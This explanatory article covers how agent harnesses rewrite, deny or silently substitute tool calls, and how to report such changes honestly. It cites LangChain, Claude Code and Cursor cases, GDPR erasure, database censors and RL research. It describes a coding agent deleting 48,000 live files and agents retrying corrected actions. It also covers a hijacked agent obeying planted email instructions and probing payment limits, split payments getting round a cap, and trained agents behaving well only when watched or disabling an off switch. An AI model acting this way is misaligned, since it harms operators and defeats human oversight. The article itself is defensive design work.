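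The fifth fix also created a new risk that the model would repeat the note to the user as its own decision, because the note was inside the model's message and looked like its own words. A later revision put a banner around the note to mark it as a system notification. zhangzhefang-github also advised developers to add standing instructions that a tool result means the tool has already run.

There is little evidence that all this worked. The proposal passed 16 automated tests, and zhangzhefang-github saw no repeated calls in a trial with Llama 3.3 70B but didn't give the number of runs. The automated tests used a stand-in for the model that accepts messages in any order, so they missed the error from OpenAI's interface. They also can't show what message a user would get from a real model.

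The strongest wording, "The task is COMPLETE", would be wrong for many safety substitutions. It is accurate when a reviewer has decided who should get an email. But if a hook has paid only a fifth of an invoice, an agent that accepted the note would stop trying to pay the rest and report that the job was finished. A note can therefore prevent repeated calls but make the agent's report to the user less accurate.

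Sydney Runkle, who reviewed the proposal for LangChain, called it "a super tricky problem to solve". Runkle didn't want to over-engineer the prompts that LangChain adds in the background, and promised to discuss the matter with the team. The proposal was still awaiting a decision in mid-November 2025. LangChain has since adopted a notice whose wording and placement both differ from the proposal's.

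### LangChain's current notice and its two warnings

LangChain's *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware*, the reference page for the review feature, lists this notice as a setting that is on by default. The software puts a single notice before the edited call's result, in the same message, so the notice can't come between a call and its result, and the model is less likely to mistake it for its own text. The notice describes the change as "intentional and authorized", information missing from lesong36's transcript, and doesn't describe the task as complete.

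LangChain's JavaScript version gives the agent this notice only if the software pauses separately for each call. By default, it pauses once for all the calls in a turn, so a developer who doesn't change this setting gets edits without a notice.

The documentation also warns reviewers to edit conservatively, because a large change may lead the model to rethink its approach, run the tool several times or do something unexpected. The number of arguments changed is a poor guide to how large an edit is. Lowering a payment from 5,000 euros to 1,000 changes one number but leaves most of the request unmet, which prompted lesong36's agent to try again. LangChain also prevents a reviewer from switching to a different tool when the software pauses for each call separately. A reviewer could then set a delete tool to its soft mode but couldn't replace it with an archive tool.

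The other warning is against denying an action with "respond", the option to answer in place of a tool. If the agent tries to delete a file and the reviewer responds "Leave that one for now", the result is marked as a success. A careful model may still treat the reply as a denial, but another may tell the user that the file is gone.

A reviewer can deny a tool call in LangChain with "reject", which returns an error. If the reviewer gives no reason, the model receives a default message that the tool did not run, with an instruction not to retry the same call unless the user asks. For tools that change something, LangChain recommends a more specific message on whether the agent should give up, ask a question or try a safer alternative.

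Even an accurate receipt can affect the final answer in unintended ways. In May 2026 a developer proposed shortening the receipt from LangChain's to-do list tool. The existing receipt repeated the whole list, and when every item was marked "completed", some models gave the user an empty recap instead of the requested answer. This is a reason to test receipts by reading the agent's final messages as well as its next calls.

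### When a customer has a right to erasure

The harm a false report does depends on what the user does with it. The office's former customer wants their data erased, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation may oblige the office to do it. Article 17 gives people a right to erasure "without undue delay" in certain cases, such as when an organisation no longer needs their data for its original purpose. Article 12 gives the organisation one month to tell the person what it has done. The organisation can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous, but it must explain the delay within the first month.

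Suppose the request arrives on 1 March. The agent asks for a permanent deletion on 2 March, the hook runs a soft delete with a 90-day retention period instead, and the agent reports that the record is deleted. The manager writes to the customer that the office has erased their data, but the office holds it until 31 May, two months after the deadline for a reply. If an administrator restores a batch of deleted records in April, the customer could start getting marketing emails after being told in writing that their data had been erased.

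A soft delete is hard to defend as a form of erasure. The regulation counts storage as processing, so the office is still processing a hidden record. Hiding a record is much closer to "restriction of processing", the regulation's separate term for marking stored data to limit its future use. A person can request restriction while disputing the accuracy of their data, for example.

The UK has kept the same right to erasure in its own law, but its regulator's guidance accepts that data may stay in a backup until the organisation overwrites it on schedule. Until then, the organisation must put the data "beyond use", meaning it doesn't use the backup copy for any other purpose. It must also tell the person clearly what will happen to their data, including in backups.

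The office could not easily rely on this for record 4471. The allowance is for backups that are difficult to change, but the office has a working permanent mode and has only forbidden the agent to use it. Authorised staff could purge the record the same day. Even if a regulator accepted the delay, the letter to the customer would still be wrong because it doesn't mention the remaining copy.

Sometimes the office must keep part of the record, because one exception to the right to erasure covers data that the law requires an organisation to keep. This may include old invoices needed for tax. If the office refuses a request, it has to give its reasons and tell the person that they can complain to the regulator. If the agent reports that the record is "deleted" when part of it was kept, the office would not know from the report that it owes the person this explanation.

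So the manager needs a message like "Record 4471 is hidden but not erased. An administrator must purge it before we reply to the customer, by 1 April at the latest." A refusal would work almost as well, because the manager would also know that the request was still open.

### Part payments and partial totals

A false report about an invoice costs less and is usually discovered sooner, because the supplier has a reason to complain. Under the EU's 2011 directive on late payment, a business can charge interest on overdue amounts at least eight percentage points above the European Central Bank's reference rate. It can also claim at least 40 euros for recovery costs. At an interest rate of 10% a year, paying a 4,000-euro invoice a month late would cost the office about 33 euros in interest plus the 40 euros.

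The dispute with Brandt may be worse than the charge. When Brandt sends a reminder, the manager reads in the agent's report that the office has paid, and replies that Brandt must have made a mistake. If the manager asks the agent to check, it finds its call for 5,000 euros and the receipt, and may confirm that Brandt is wrong. The bank statement would show what was actually paid, but the manager has no reason to open it until Brandt insists.

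Perhaps nobody will ever complain about the redacted salary file, because the total of 400,000 euros looks reasonable and only the directors and whoever handles their pay could see that it is too low. If the manager puts the figure in a loan application, the bank will judge the company on staff costs that are a third too low.

Telling the agent about a substitution may not keep the user informed, because the caveat can be lost each time someone shortens or copies the result. Suppose the agent receives the note "Two rows removed: directors' pay" and mentions it at the end of a two-page report. The manager then asks for a one-line version, and the agent writes "Staff costs are 400,000 euros" without mentioning that directors' pay was removed.

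It is safer to include the limit in the figure's label. "Pay for the ten employees below director level: 400,000 euros" remains true when somebody pastes it into a spreadsheet. An agent often takes its labels from the data, so the hook could encourage this by renaming the `salary` column in the redacted file to `salary_excluding_directors`. The new name must still fit the structure that the tool and later calls expect.

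### Messages, logs and statuses

All of these remedies still depend on the agent to pass the information on. The harness knows which action it ran, so it can also inform the user directly, using text that ordinary code fills in from the two calls. The office could do this in several ways:

| Method | What the manager sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Message from the harness | "Invoice 2231: paid 1,000 of 5,000 euros. 4,000 euros still to pay." | It may contradict the agent's report, or arrive when nobody is watching |
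| Log of actions | Each requested action beside the executed one | People seldom open a log until they suspect a problem |
| Status on the job | The invoice marked "partly paid" in the task list or the accounts | Someone has to define what remains, and update the status when it is done |

A message to the user works best beside the agent's closing report. If it appears when the hook runs, the user may miss it among dozens of routine steps, and if the agent works overnight, no one will be at the screen. The harness could hold the closing report, as AgentSpec's end-of-task rules would allow, and put a list of unfinished work above it. The harness should label the list as its own, so that a manager who reads "4,000 euros still to pay" above "I've paid the invoice" knows to believe the list.

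A log can contain more detail. An entry for the payment might look like this:

```
Requested:  pay_invoice(supplier="Brandt", invoice="2231", amount=5000)
Executed:   pay_invoice(supplier="Brandt", invoice="2231", amount=1000)
Remaining:  4000 euros, needs the manager's approval
```

When Brandt complains, the manager can find the cause in the log within a minute instead of questioning the agent. A log also helps with erasure, because under the regulation organisations should be able to show that they comply, and an entry could give the date of the purge. The entry should identify the customer only by record number, or the log will preserve the name and address that the office promised to erase.

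A status is the only one of these methods that stays in view until somebody acts. The harness can apply the rule that a job is "done" only if its "Remaining" line is empty. Each job should have its own label, because a manager who sees "partly done" on the whole session won't know where to look. The label should also describe what happened. "Partly done" fits the invoice, but the migration that got only a dry run is "checked, not run", and the customer's record is "hidden, awaiting erasure". The office would also need a message about anything with a deadline, since a status can go unread in a task list.

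Current software provides only some of this. Anthropic's hooks have a separate field for a message to the user. When a reviewer rejects a call or answers in place of a tool, LangChain labels the message it writes so that an application can display it differently from a real result. Releasebot's *LangChain Updates & Release Notes* (2026) dates this feature in the Python version to 18 November 2026. But LangChain doesn't label the result of an edited call. An application that relies on the labels can show the user that a reviewer stopped an email, but if the reviewer redirected the email instead, the application will display the result like any other.

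### Too many notices

If the harness reports every change, users may stop reading the reports. Hospitals have had this problem with software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions. In a 2006 review of the research, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those decisions were probably correct, because the alerts often didn't apply to the patient. But a doctor who dismisses irrelevant alerts all day is more likely to dismiss an important one.

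An agent could produce far more notices than a prescribing system. Suppose the office's harness redirects 60 temporary files to a sandbox in one morning and lowers one payment. If it sends a separate notice for each change, the manager has to find the one that matters among 61. It could instead record the file redirects in the log, or mention them in a single line, and send a separate notice only for the payment.

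Some substitutions need no notice because the user would do nothing differently if they knew. If Claude Code lowers a command's time limit and the command still finishes well within it, the user gets the result they requested. The same is true when the agent writes a temporary file to a different folder, reads it back and deletes it before the job ends. A log entry is enough for these substitutions, in case something breaks later.

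A notice can also become necessary after the substitution. If the command runs out of time, the lower limit matters, and if the temporary file turns out to be a report that the manager wants to keep, they need to know where it is. The harness can wait for such an event and report the substitution then.

Users should always get a notice when the agent substitutes a part payment, a dry run in place of a migration, or a redaction that changes a total, because someone still has work to do or a figure to correct. These substitutions are likely to be a small share of the agent's calls, so reporting them all shouldn't overwhelm anyone. If they happen many times a day, the payment limit or the agent's permissions probably don't suit its job, and the office should change those instead of hiding the notices.

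Soft deletes are harder to classify, because tidying the customer list and honouring an erasure request produce the same call to the delete tool, but only the erasure request needs a notice. The office could make the tool require a reason for each deletion, so that an erasure request always triggers a notice with the deadline. If the agent gives an unclear reason, the harness should send the notice anyway, because a missing notice could lead the office to break the law, while an unnecessary one wastes a few seconds.

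## When the replacement is wrong, unchecked or never applied

Substitution protects the office only if the substitute is safer than the original and actually runs. A notice to the manager is only as accurate as the harness's information. Suppose the payment hook lowers Brandt's payment from 5,000 euros to 1,000, but a fault in the harness discards the change and the bank sends all 5,000. If the harness builds its notice from the hook's output, the manager reads "paid 1,000 of 5,000 euros" and approves another 4,000. Brandt then has 9,000 euros for a 5,000-euro invoice.

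### A rewrite that never reached the file

In August 2026 a user of Cursor, the coding agent from the PocketOS case, reported a fault of this kind on the company's forum, in *preToolUse hook updated_input silently discarded for Write tool (file creation/edit)*. The user had written a hook that replaced the text of every new file with a marker and requested a person's approval, then told the agent to create a file containing a particular phrase. Cursor received and logged the replacement text, but it wrote the original phrase to disk and never asked for approval.

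A reply on Cursor's behalf confirmed the fault. When the agent wrote a file, Cursor applied a hook's change to the file's path but silently dropped changes to its content. Changes to shell commands worked. An operator could therefore test a hook by redirecting a file to a sandbox folder, see it succeed, and wrongly trust the same hook to remove customers' phone numbers from the text. The reply said Cursor's developers knew about the fault, but it didn't announce a fix. Operators therefore need to test every argument that a hook changes, on the version they use.

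The reply suggested two workarounds. A second hook can correct the file after the agent saves it, but the original text is briefly on the disk, and a program that uploads new files immediately could upload it. The safer workaround is for the first hook to deny the write and tell the agent to send it again with corrected text, so the original never reaches the disk.

The log was also wrong, because it contained the rewritten text while the disk contained the original. A harness that records the hook's output as the executed action will produce a false log whenever a rewrite doesn't reach the tool. The harness should record what the tool received, or check the result afterwards.

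### Why a lost rewrite lets the original call run

A rewriting hook gives the harness two instructions, to run the call and to change its arguments first. If the harness loses the second instruction, it may still follow the first. Approval can work the other way round, with the harness running nothing until a person answers. Here a is the requested action, f(a) is the substitute and ε means that nothing runs:

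| Safeguard | If the answer arrives | If the answer gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | f(a) | a |
| Approval, where the harness waits | a or ε, as the person decides | ε |

A safeguard "fails open" if a fault lets the action through and "fails closed" if a fault stops it. An approval requirement fails closed only if the harness waits for the approval. Cursor accepted the hook's request for approval but didn't enforce it, so both of the user's safeguards failed open. A hook that denies calls can also fail open if the harness runs every call that no hook denies.

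According to Anthropic, if a Claude Code hook crashes, times out or has a mistyped file path, the tool call normally continues to the ordinary permission checks. An operator can set `onFailure` to "block" to stop the call instead.

The `onFailure` setting doesn't catch every lost rewrite. Claude Code reads a hook's new arguments only if the hook prints them as a single structured object with no other text. If the office's computer prints a greeting whenever a command shell starts, the greeting appears before the new arguments, so Claude Code treats the whole output as plain text and ignores the rewrite. Plain text doesn't count as a failure, so `onFailure` has no effect and the 5,000-euro call continues unchanged. A hook that denied the call by returning exit code 2 when it ended would still have blocked it.

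Rewrites are also weaker than denials for commands that the agent starts with Monitor, a separate Claude Code tool. A hook written for the ordinary shell tool also runs on these commands and can deny them, but Claude Code ignores the hook's rewrites.

Some data reaches the agent without a tool call. If the manager types `@` followed by the salary file's name, Claude Code by default inserts the file's contents into the message. Hooks on the reading tool don't run, so the agent receives the directors' pay.

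A fixed permission rule can cover many of these gaps. Because Claude Code applies such rules to the arguments that the hook returns, an operator can pair each rewrite with a rule that denies the original action. For example, a hook could redirect writes from `/office` to `/sandbox` while a rule denies every write to `/office`. The rule would then block a write only if the rewrite failed. Similarly, a hook could redirect ordinary reads of the salary file to the redacted copy, while a rule against reading the original would also block the `@` shortcut. For payments, the bank could enforce the 1,000-euro limit on the agent's account.

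### Permission for the action that will run

Unlike these paired rules, a check that comes before the hook's change may approve one action and let another run.

Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews calls in place of a person, has a safeguard against this. In some sessions a server reviews the call as the model wrote it, and a hook may then change the arguments. If the hook doesn't also return a decision of its own, Claude Code can deny the changed call with the explanation that "a hook changed this call's input after auto mode reviewed it". The process can then continue as follows:

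1. The agent writes the changed call itself, exactly as the hook left it.
2. The server reviews this new call.
3. The hook runs again. It can still deny the call or send it to a person, but Claude Code ignores any further changes it makes to the arguments.
4. If nothing blocks the call, Claude Code runs exactly what the server reviewed.

This costs an extra turn but, as with feedback on a blocked call, the agent writes the safer call itself.

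Claude Code doesn't require this second review for every rewrite. In the sessions that show this message, certain hooks can usually change shell commands and file edits without triggering the review. A hook can also approve its own rewrite by returning "allow" with the new arguments, although the operator's fixed rules still apply. If it returns "ask", the person sees the changed call and can judge what would actually run.

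A substitute action needs its own check, even when it looks milder than the original. Suppose a reviewer allows the agent to save a summary of salaries in the finance folder, but a hook redirects all new files to a sandbox folder that every employee can open. The redirect protects the office's files from a careless agent, but it also lets every employee read the salaries. Similarly, a manager who approves a payment of 5,000 euros has not approved a payment of 1,000.

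In general, the harness should run a replacement f(a) for an action a only if P(h, f(a)) holds, where h is the history of actions that have run and P is the operator's rule. Once the harness has replaced a, it doesn't matter whether P(h, a) holds. Soundness also applies to the sequence that runs.

### When two hooks change the same call

A harness may have several hooks for one tool, perhaps written by different people. Suppose the office has one hook that lowers payments to 1,000 euros and another that replaces the account number with the one in the supplier file. The agent requests a payment of 5,000 euros to an account number it found in an email. Both hooks receive the original call.

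| | Account | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's call | From the email | 5,000 euros |
| Output of the limit hook | From the email | 1,000 euros |
| Output of the account hook | From the supplier file | 5,000 euros |
| What the rules require | From the supplier file | 1,000 euros |

A rewrite in Claude Code replaces the whole set of arguments, so if one hook corrects a payment's amount and another corrects its account, neither output contains both corrections. If the harness uses only one output, the payment still breaks a rule. Claude Code runs hooks in parallel and they can finish in any order, so a harness that kept the last output might overpay on one run and pay the wrong account on another.

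Anthropic advises developers to write hooks that don't rely on another hook having run first. This is easy for hooks that only make decisions, because Claude Code uses the most restrictive answer, so a single denial outweighs any number of approvals. Rewrites have no similar ranking. For example, paying 1,000 euros to the wrong account is neither stricter nor more lenient than paying 5,000 euros to the right one.

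Running the hooks one after another, with each receiving the previous one's output, would fix this example, but the result can then depend on the order. Suppose one hook adds a 20-euro transfer fee and another lowers the total to the 1,000-euro limit. If the fee hook runs first, the office pays 1,000 euros, but if it runs second, the office pays 1,020 euros and breaks the rule.

Kubernetes has to handle the same problem, because outside programs called admission webhooks can change a request before the server stores it. The server first calls the webhooks that change requests, one at a time, and then calls those that can only accept or reject, so the last check covers the finished request. An operator can imitate this by putting all the changes to a tool's calls into one hook, in a fixed order, and then applying a permission rule to the result.

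Kubernetes may call a webhook a second time if another one has changed the request since. Its documentation therefore advises authors to make webhooks idempotent, which means that applying the change twice has the same result as applying it once:

f(f(a)) = f(a)

Lowering a payment to 1,000 euros twice has the same result as doing it once, but Anthropic's example sandbox hook adds `/sandbox` to every path, even one that already starts with it. An agent that notices the new path in its receipt and saves a corrected report there would create a second file at `/sandbox/sandbox/office/report.txt` and leave the first uncorrected. Checking for the prefix before adding it would prevent this.

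Kubernetes also has controllers, programs that repeatedly compare a system with a description of how it should be and correct any difference. If a webhook changes a value that a controller has set, the controller may set it back, and the two can keep undoing each other's changes. The Kubernetes documentation warns that controllers may break when an object differs from the one they requested. It also says that filling in a missing value is less risky than overwriting one in the request. Lowering 5,000 to 1,000 overwrites a value, so it is the riskier kind of change.

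When an agent notices that the result doesn't match the user's request, it can act like a controller and keep trying to correct the difference. In the LangChain case, a reviewer edited the agent's email, and the agent then tried to send the original version again. Such a loop mostly wastes calls when it involves emails or file paths, but a payment loop sends more money each time it repeats.

### Five payments of 1,000 euros

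Suppose the office agent checks the bank statement after its first payment, finds that the office still owes Brandt 4,000 euros, and requests a transfer for that amount. The hook lowers this transfer to 1,000 euros as well. The agent keeps checking the statement and requesting transfers until it has paid the whole invoice.

| Transfer | Requested | Executed | Total requested | Total executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
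| 1 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 14,000 | 4,000 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 |

Each transfer stays within the 1,000-euro limit, but Brandt receives the full 5,000 without the manager's approval. The agent can do this without trying to evade the rule, just by continuing the job it was given, because the hook has turned a forbidden payment into five permitted ones. If the hook had refused the payment, the agent would have had to come up with the idea of splitting it.

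The office could add a second rule that the agent may send at most 3,000 euros to one supplier in a day. To apply it, the harness has to keep a running total of either executed or requested transfers. If it counts executed transfers, the first three run and the fourth fails, because it would bring the total to 4,000. If it counts requested transfers, the total is 5,000 after the first one. The harness would then refuse even a separate 200-euro payment to Brandt that afternoon, although the office had sent only 1,000 euros.

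Counting requests makes the harness too strict in this case, but it can also make it too lenient. Suppose the limit is 3,000 euros and the agent has made three ordinary payments of 1,000. It then asks to cancel one, but a hook turns the cancellation into a dry run. If the harness counts requests, its total drops to 2,000 and it allows another payment of 1,000, so the office has sent 4,000 euros. A harness that counted executed actions would still have a total of 3,000 and would refuse the payment.

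Rules about the order of tool calls have the same weakness. If the agent must back up the database before a migration and a hook replaces the backup with a dry run, a history of requests will list a backup that was never made. The harness would then allow the migration even though there is no backup to restore if it fails.

Counting executed actions is harder than it sounds, because the harness may not know straight away what ran. If the agent writes all five payment calls in one turn and the harness checks them together, each check may find a total of zero and let its payment through. The harness can prevent this by reserving an amount when it approves a payment. Let S be the total that the bank has confirmed, R the total reserved for payments still in progress, and L the daily limit. The harness should allow a payment of x only if:

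S + R + x ≤ L

With a limit of 3,000 euros, the first three calls reserve all of it and the fourth fails, even if the bank hasn't confirmed any payments yet. The harness moves an amount from R to S if the bank confirms the payment, and releases it if the payment fails. If the connection breaks and nobody knows whether the money went out, the amount should stay reserved until someone checks the account.

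The harness must also perform the check and the reservation as a single step. Otherwise, two calls could both pass the check before either reserves its amount.

### A test copy with links to the real files

A sandbox can fail even when every action runs as planned, if the copy isn't separate from the original. A developer described such a case in September 2026, after asking Claude Code to update a copy of a software project on a Windows computer. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent deleted the 48,000 files while rebuilding a testing environment.

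*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account. The agent found that the existing script couldn't update the copy in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 directory junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The agent's script left the junctions intact but followed them and deleted the files it found in the live project.

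The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files. Only 7,332 belonged to the old copy, the folder that the agent had meant to clear. The developer identified the other 48,218, about 87%, as live files. The script also damaged the project's local version history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on another server. By the time the agent told the developer that it had broken something, the script had finished.

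All of this comes from the developer. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports that the live files disappeared in 103 seconds and that the developer has since deleted the Reddit post describing the incident. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The mechanism is still plausible, because any script that treats links as ordinary folders can delete the files they point to.

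The operator of a sandbox hook could easily lose files in the same way, although no hook replaced a call in this case. If the hook adds `/sandbox` to the start of a path, a link inside that folder can still lead to the real files. A check of the path text alone would approve the deletion. A dry run might not have revealed the problem either, because the script would probably have listed the live files under paths that began with the copy's name. The number of files would have been the warning sign, if anyone had known how many the copy should contain.

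A hook on the shell tool would also have had only one chance to intervene, because the agent could start the script with a single call and the script then deleted the files without further tool calls. A hook that turned each deletion command into a soft delete would have missed every deletion inside the script.

Protection therefore has to come from the operating system, which handles each deletion separately and can check where a path really leads. Claude Code has a built-in sandbox that limits which files a command can reach, but Antipov points out that it doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, a Microsoft feature for running Linux programs. Running the agent under a user account that can't change the live project would give similar protection on both Linux and Windows.

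The office's database copy could have other kinds of links. The customer records in `customers_copy` contain real email addresses, so a migration script that messages each customer when their details change would email 8,200 people during the test. The copy might also store customers' documents as links to the live document folder, so that deleting a record in the copy deletes the real document. Before the agent starts, someone needs to list every link, network connection and password in the copy, and remove or replace those that lead to a live system.

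## Whether to tell the agent

An office that has tested its hooks and sandbox knows which action will run, but it still has to decide what to tell the agent in the receipt. When the hook lowers Brandt's payment, the agent could get only "Transfer complete", or it could also learn that 4,000 euros remain unpaid. An honest agent needs this extra information to plan its next steps and write an accurate report. Pakhomov and colleagues found that a truthful, specific note improved later work. The arguments for withholding the information mostly concern other agents, such as one that an attacker has hijacked or one that is still learning from the results of its actions.

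### What a notice gives away

Suppose the office agent follows instructions planted in an email and starts sending money to an attacker. It requests 5,000 euros and reads in the notice that the harness pays at most 1,000 at a time. After that one call, it can request payments of exactly 1,000. If the harness refused without giving the number, the agent would have to search for it, and halving the range each time would take up to 13 attempts to find a whole-euro limit between 1 and 5,000. If every receipt said "Transfer complete", the agent could not learn the limit from the receipts.

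For a payment limit, this advantage is small. The agent can find the real amount on the bank statement, and knowing the limit doesn't raise it. If a limit protects the office only while nobody knows the number, the office needs a better rule, such as a cap on the daily total.

Not telling the agent is more useful when the check involves judgement. Suppose a filter removes any personal data it finds in outgoing emails. If it sends a notice after each removal, a hijacked agent can keep rewording the message until the notices stop. Without notices, the agent can't tell which wording got through, unless the attacker can read the emails that arrive.

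The harness can rarely detect whether an agent has been hijacked, so an operator who hides substitutions to frustrate attackers also misleads the agent in every ordinary session. When there is good evidence of an attack, ending the session protects the office better than sending a false receipt. Security staff sometimes let an intruder continue in a decoy system to watch them, but they make that decision about a particular intruder.

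### False answers and refusals in databases

Database researchers have studied a closely related choice for decades. *Foundations of secure deductive databases* (Bonatti, Kraus and Subrahmanian, 1995) develops a logic for databases that may give users false answers to protect secrets. It covers databases that answer only "yes" or "no" and databases that can also answer "don't know". For the first kind, it proves that answering securely is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

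Later work in this field, known as controlled query evaluation, adds a program called a censor. The censor keeps a log of what the user knows, including every earlier answer. Before the database answers a new question, the censor checks whether the true answer, combined with the log, would reveal a secret. If it would, the censor either refuses to answer or gives a false answer, which the researchers call lying.

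Suppose the office's staff database contains two secrets, and both are true:

- A: the office is laying off Ito.
- B: the office is laying off Lund.

The agent asks about Ito and then about Lund, and the censor falsely answers "no" both times. The agent then asks whether the office is laying off Ito or Lund. The true answer is "yes", but it would contradict the two earlier answers, so the censor has to give a third false one.

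If the agent asks the combined question first, the censor can get stuck:

| Question | True answer | Censor that protects A and B separately | Censor that also protects "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the office laying off Ito or Lund? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is the office laying off Ito? | Yes | No | No |
| What the agent can conclude | | The office is laying off Lund | The office is laying off neither |

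The first censor answers the combined question truthfully because "yes" doesn't identify either person. When the agent asks about Ito, a true answer would reveal A, and a false one reveals B by elimination. To avoid this, Biskup, Seiler and Weibert, in *Controlled Query Evaluation and Inference-free View Updates*, have the censor lie whenever:

log ∪ {true answer} ⊨ A ∨ B

The symbol ⊨ means "logically implies", and A ∨ B means "A or B". With more secrets, the censor has to protect the statement that at least one of them is true. If an office has 40 employees and each possible layoff is a secret, the censor must deny that the office is laying off anyone, even if revealing only that there will be layoffs would be harmless.

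The censor must then give false answers about other subjects too. If the agent knows that the office pays severance only to people it lays off, the censor must also deny that the office is paying any severance. An agent preparing next year's budget would leave that cost out.

Refusing avoids false answers, but a refusal can itself reveal the secret. Suppose the censor refuses only when the true answer would expose a layoff. If the agent asks about Ito and the office isn't laying Ito off, the censor can safely answer "no". A refusal therefore means "yes". In *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, Biskup and Weibert explain that the censor must refuse in both cases:

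| True answer | Refusing only when the answer is secret | Refusing safely |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Refuses | Refuses |
| No | Answers "no" | Refuses |

Even the answer "unknown" can reveal a secret. *Censors for Boolean Description Logic* (Studer and Werner, 2014) describes a simple database that records a as true, b as false and c as unknown. Suppose the secrets are that a is true and that b is false. The database can truthfully confirm to a user that c implies a and that b implies c. If the user then asks about c, "true" would reveal that a is true, and "false" would reveal that b is false. "Unknown" would reveal both, because the database could confirm the two implications while c was unknown only if it recorded a as true and b as false, so the censor has to refuse to answer. Biskup and Weibert's censor for incomplete databases needs three extra kinds of refusal for such reasons, and they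 prove that no safe censor of this type can work with fewer.

Studer and Werner compare the two methods and prove that a censor that lies can intervene only on answers that would leak a secret and still leave every secret deniable to someone who knows how the censor works, while a censor that never lies cannot do both. Biskup and Bonatti (2002), in *Controlled Query Evaluation for Known Policies by Combining Lying and Refusal*, show that a mixture of the two methods can be more helpful than either alone.

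So for secrecy, the theory partly supports silent substitution. But it measures harm by how often the censor changes an answer, not by what the user does with the result. Biskup and Weibert point out that refusal keeps every answer reliable, which matters, for example, when doctors and nurses choose medication. The office agent could mark the severance cost as missing after a refusal, but after a false answer it would enter zero.

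The theory also gives only limited support for hiding the rule. Biskup and Weibert assume that the user knows which facts the censor protects and how it works. They note that a censor can be less restrictive if the user doesn't know the list of secrets, so hiding a rule about data has some value. This argument doesn't apply to a payment limit, because it protects money rather than information.

### Updates that never happened

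Biskup and colleagues' database can also falsely report that a change succeeded. Suppose it has a rule that nobody the office is laying off can join next spring's project, and the agent tries to add Lund. If the database returns an error that mentions the rule, the agent learns that Lund is being laid off. Their algorithm would instead return "Update successful" and leave the data unchanged.

The censor adds the false update to its log, so if the agent later asks who is on the project, the database lists Lund. Later answers all stay consistent with the false receipt because they go through the same censor.

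A harness has much less control over what the agent can learn. To keep "Transfer complete" consistent after a payment of 1,000 euros, it would also have to alter the bank statement, the accounts and any reminder from Brandt. The manager uses some of the same records, so altering them would also deceive the people the harness is supposed to serve. If the harness changes only the receipt, the agent may discover the discrepancy later, with no explanation for it.

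A true receipt can also reveal confidential information. Suppose the agent knows that either Ito or Lund must always be on call. It puts Ito on call, and the receipt reads "Ito's status changed to on call". Ito can't have been on call before, so Lund must have been. Biskup and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that reporting accepted changes truthfully isn't enough to protect a database's secrets. So where a rule protects confidential data, the operator has to check ordinary success messages as well as notices.

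### Agents that learn while a supervisor changes their actions

Another argument for silence is that a notice may teach an agent to avoid correction. An office agent's model normally doesn't change during a job, but developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied what happens if a supervisor changes the program's actions during training. The usual mathematical model describes an environment by its possible states, the available actions, how each action changes the state, and the rewards. Langlois and Everitt add one more function:

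P_A(a | π, s)

This is the probability that action a runs in state s when the agent follows policy π, its rule for choosing actions. The policy determines which action the agent requests, and P_A determines which action runs.

Whether the agent learns to avoid changes depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from running action a in state s. After each step, it updates the estimate:

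Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here a is the action that ran, R is the reward and s′ is the next state. The number α sets how far the estimate moves, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The maximum covers every possible next action a′, so the formula assumes the agent will be free to take the best one. It does not account for the chance that the supervisor will step in.

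| Algorithm | How it values what comes next | Response to changed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | By the best possible next action | Ignores them |
| Virtual Sarsa | By the next action its own policy would choose | Ignores them |
| Empirical Sarsa | By the next action that actually runs | Avoids situations where the supervisor is likely to step in |
| Evolution strategies | By the total reward of a whole policy | Avoids changes in any way that raises the reward |

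Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning learns the policy that would be best without a supervisor, if it keeps running every action in every state. A rule that never lets a particular action run would break that condition, and the agent would never find out what reward the action brings.

They then tested the algorithms in a small game. The agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and the game switches that choice 10% of the time. The agent can then complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the scoring for an extra point. Completing it earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent scores −3.

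All 100 training runs of each algorithm gave the same result. The last column follows from the rules of the game:

| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit the flaw | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit the flaw | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |

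An agent that chose reality and completed the task properly in both places would average 1.8. Evolution strategies scored higher by behaving well only where the supervisor was watching. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low scores, because they fail repeatedly, which makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

Ignoring changes has a drawback too. In another test, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but the whisky made many of its later actions random. The algorithms that left their off switch alone also drank the whisky, because they ignored both kinds of interference. The other two avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch.

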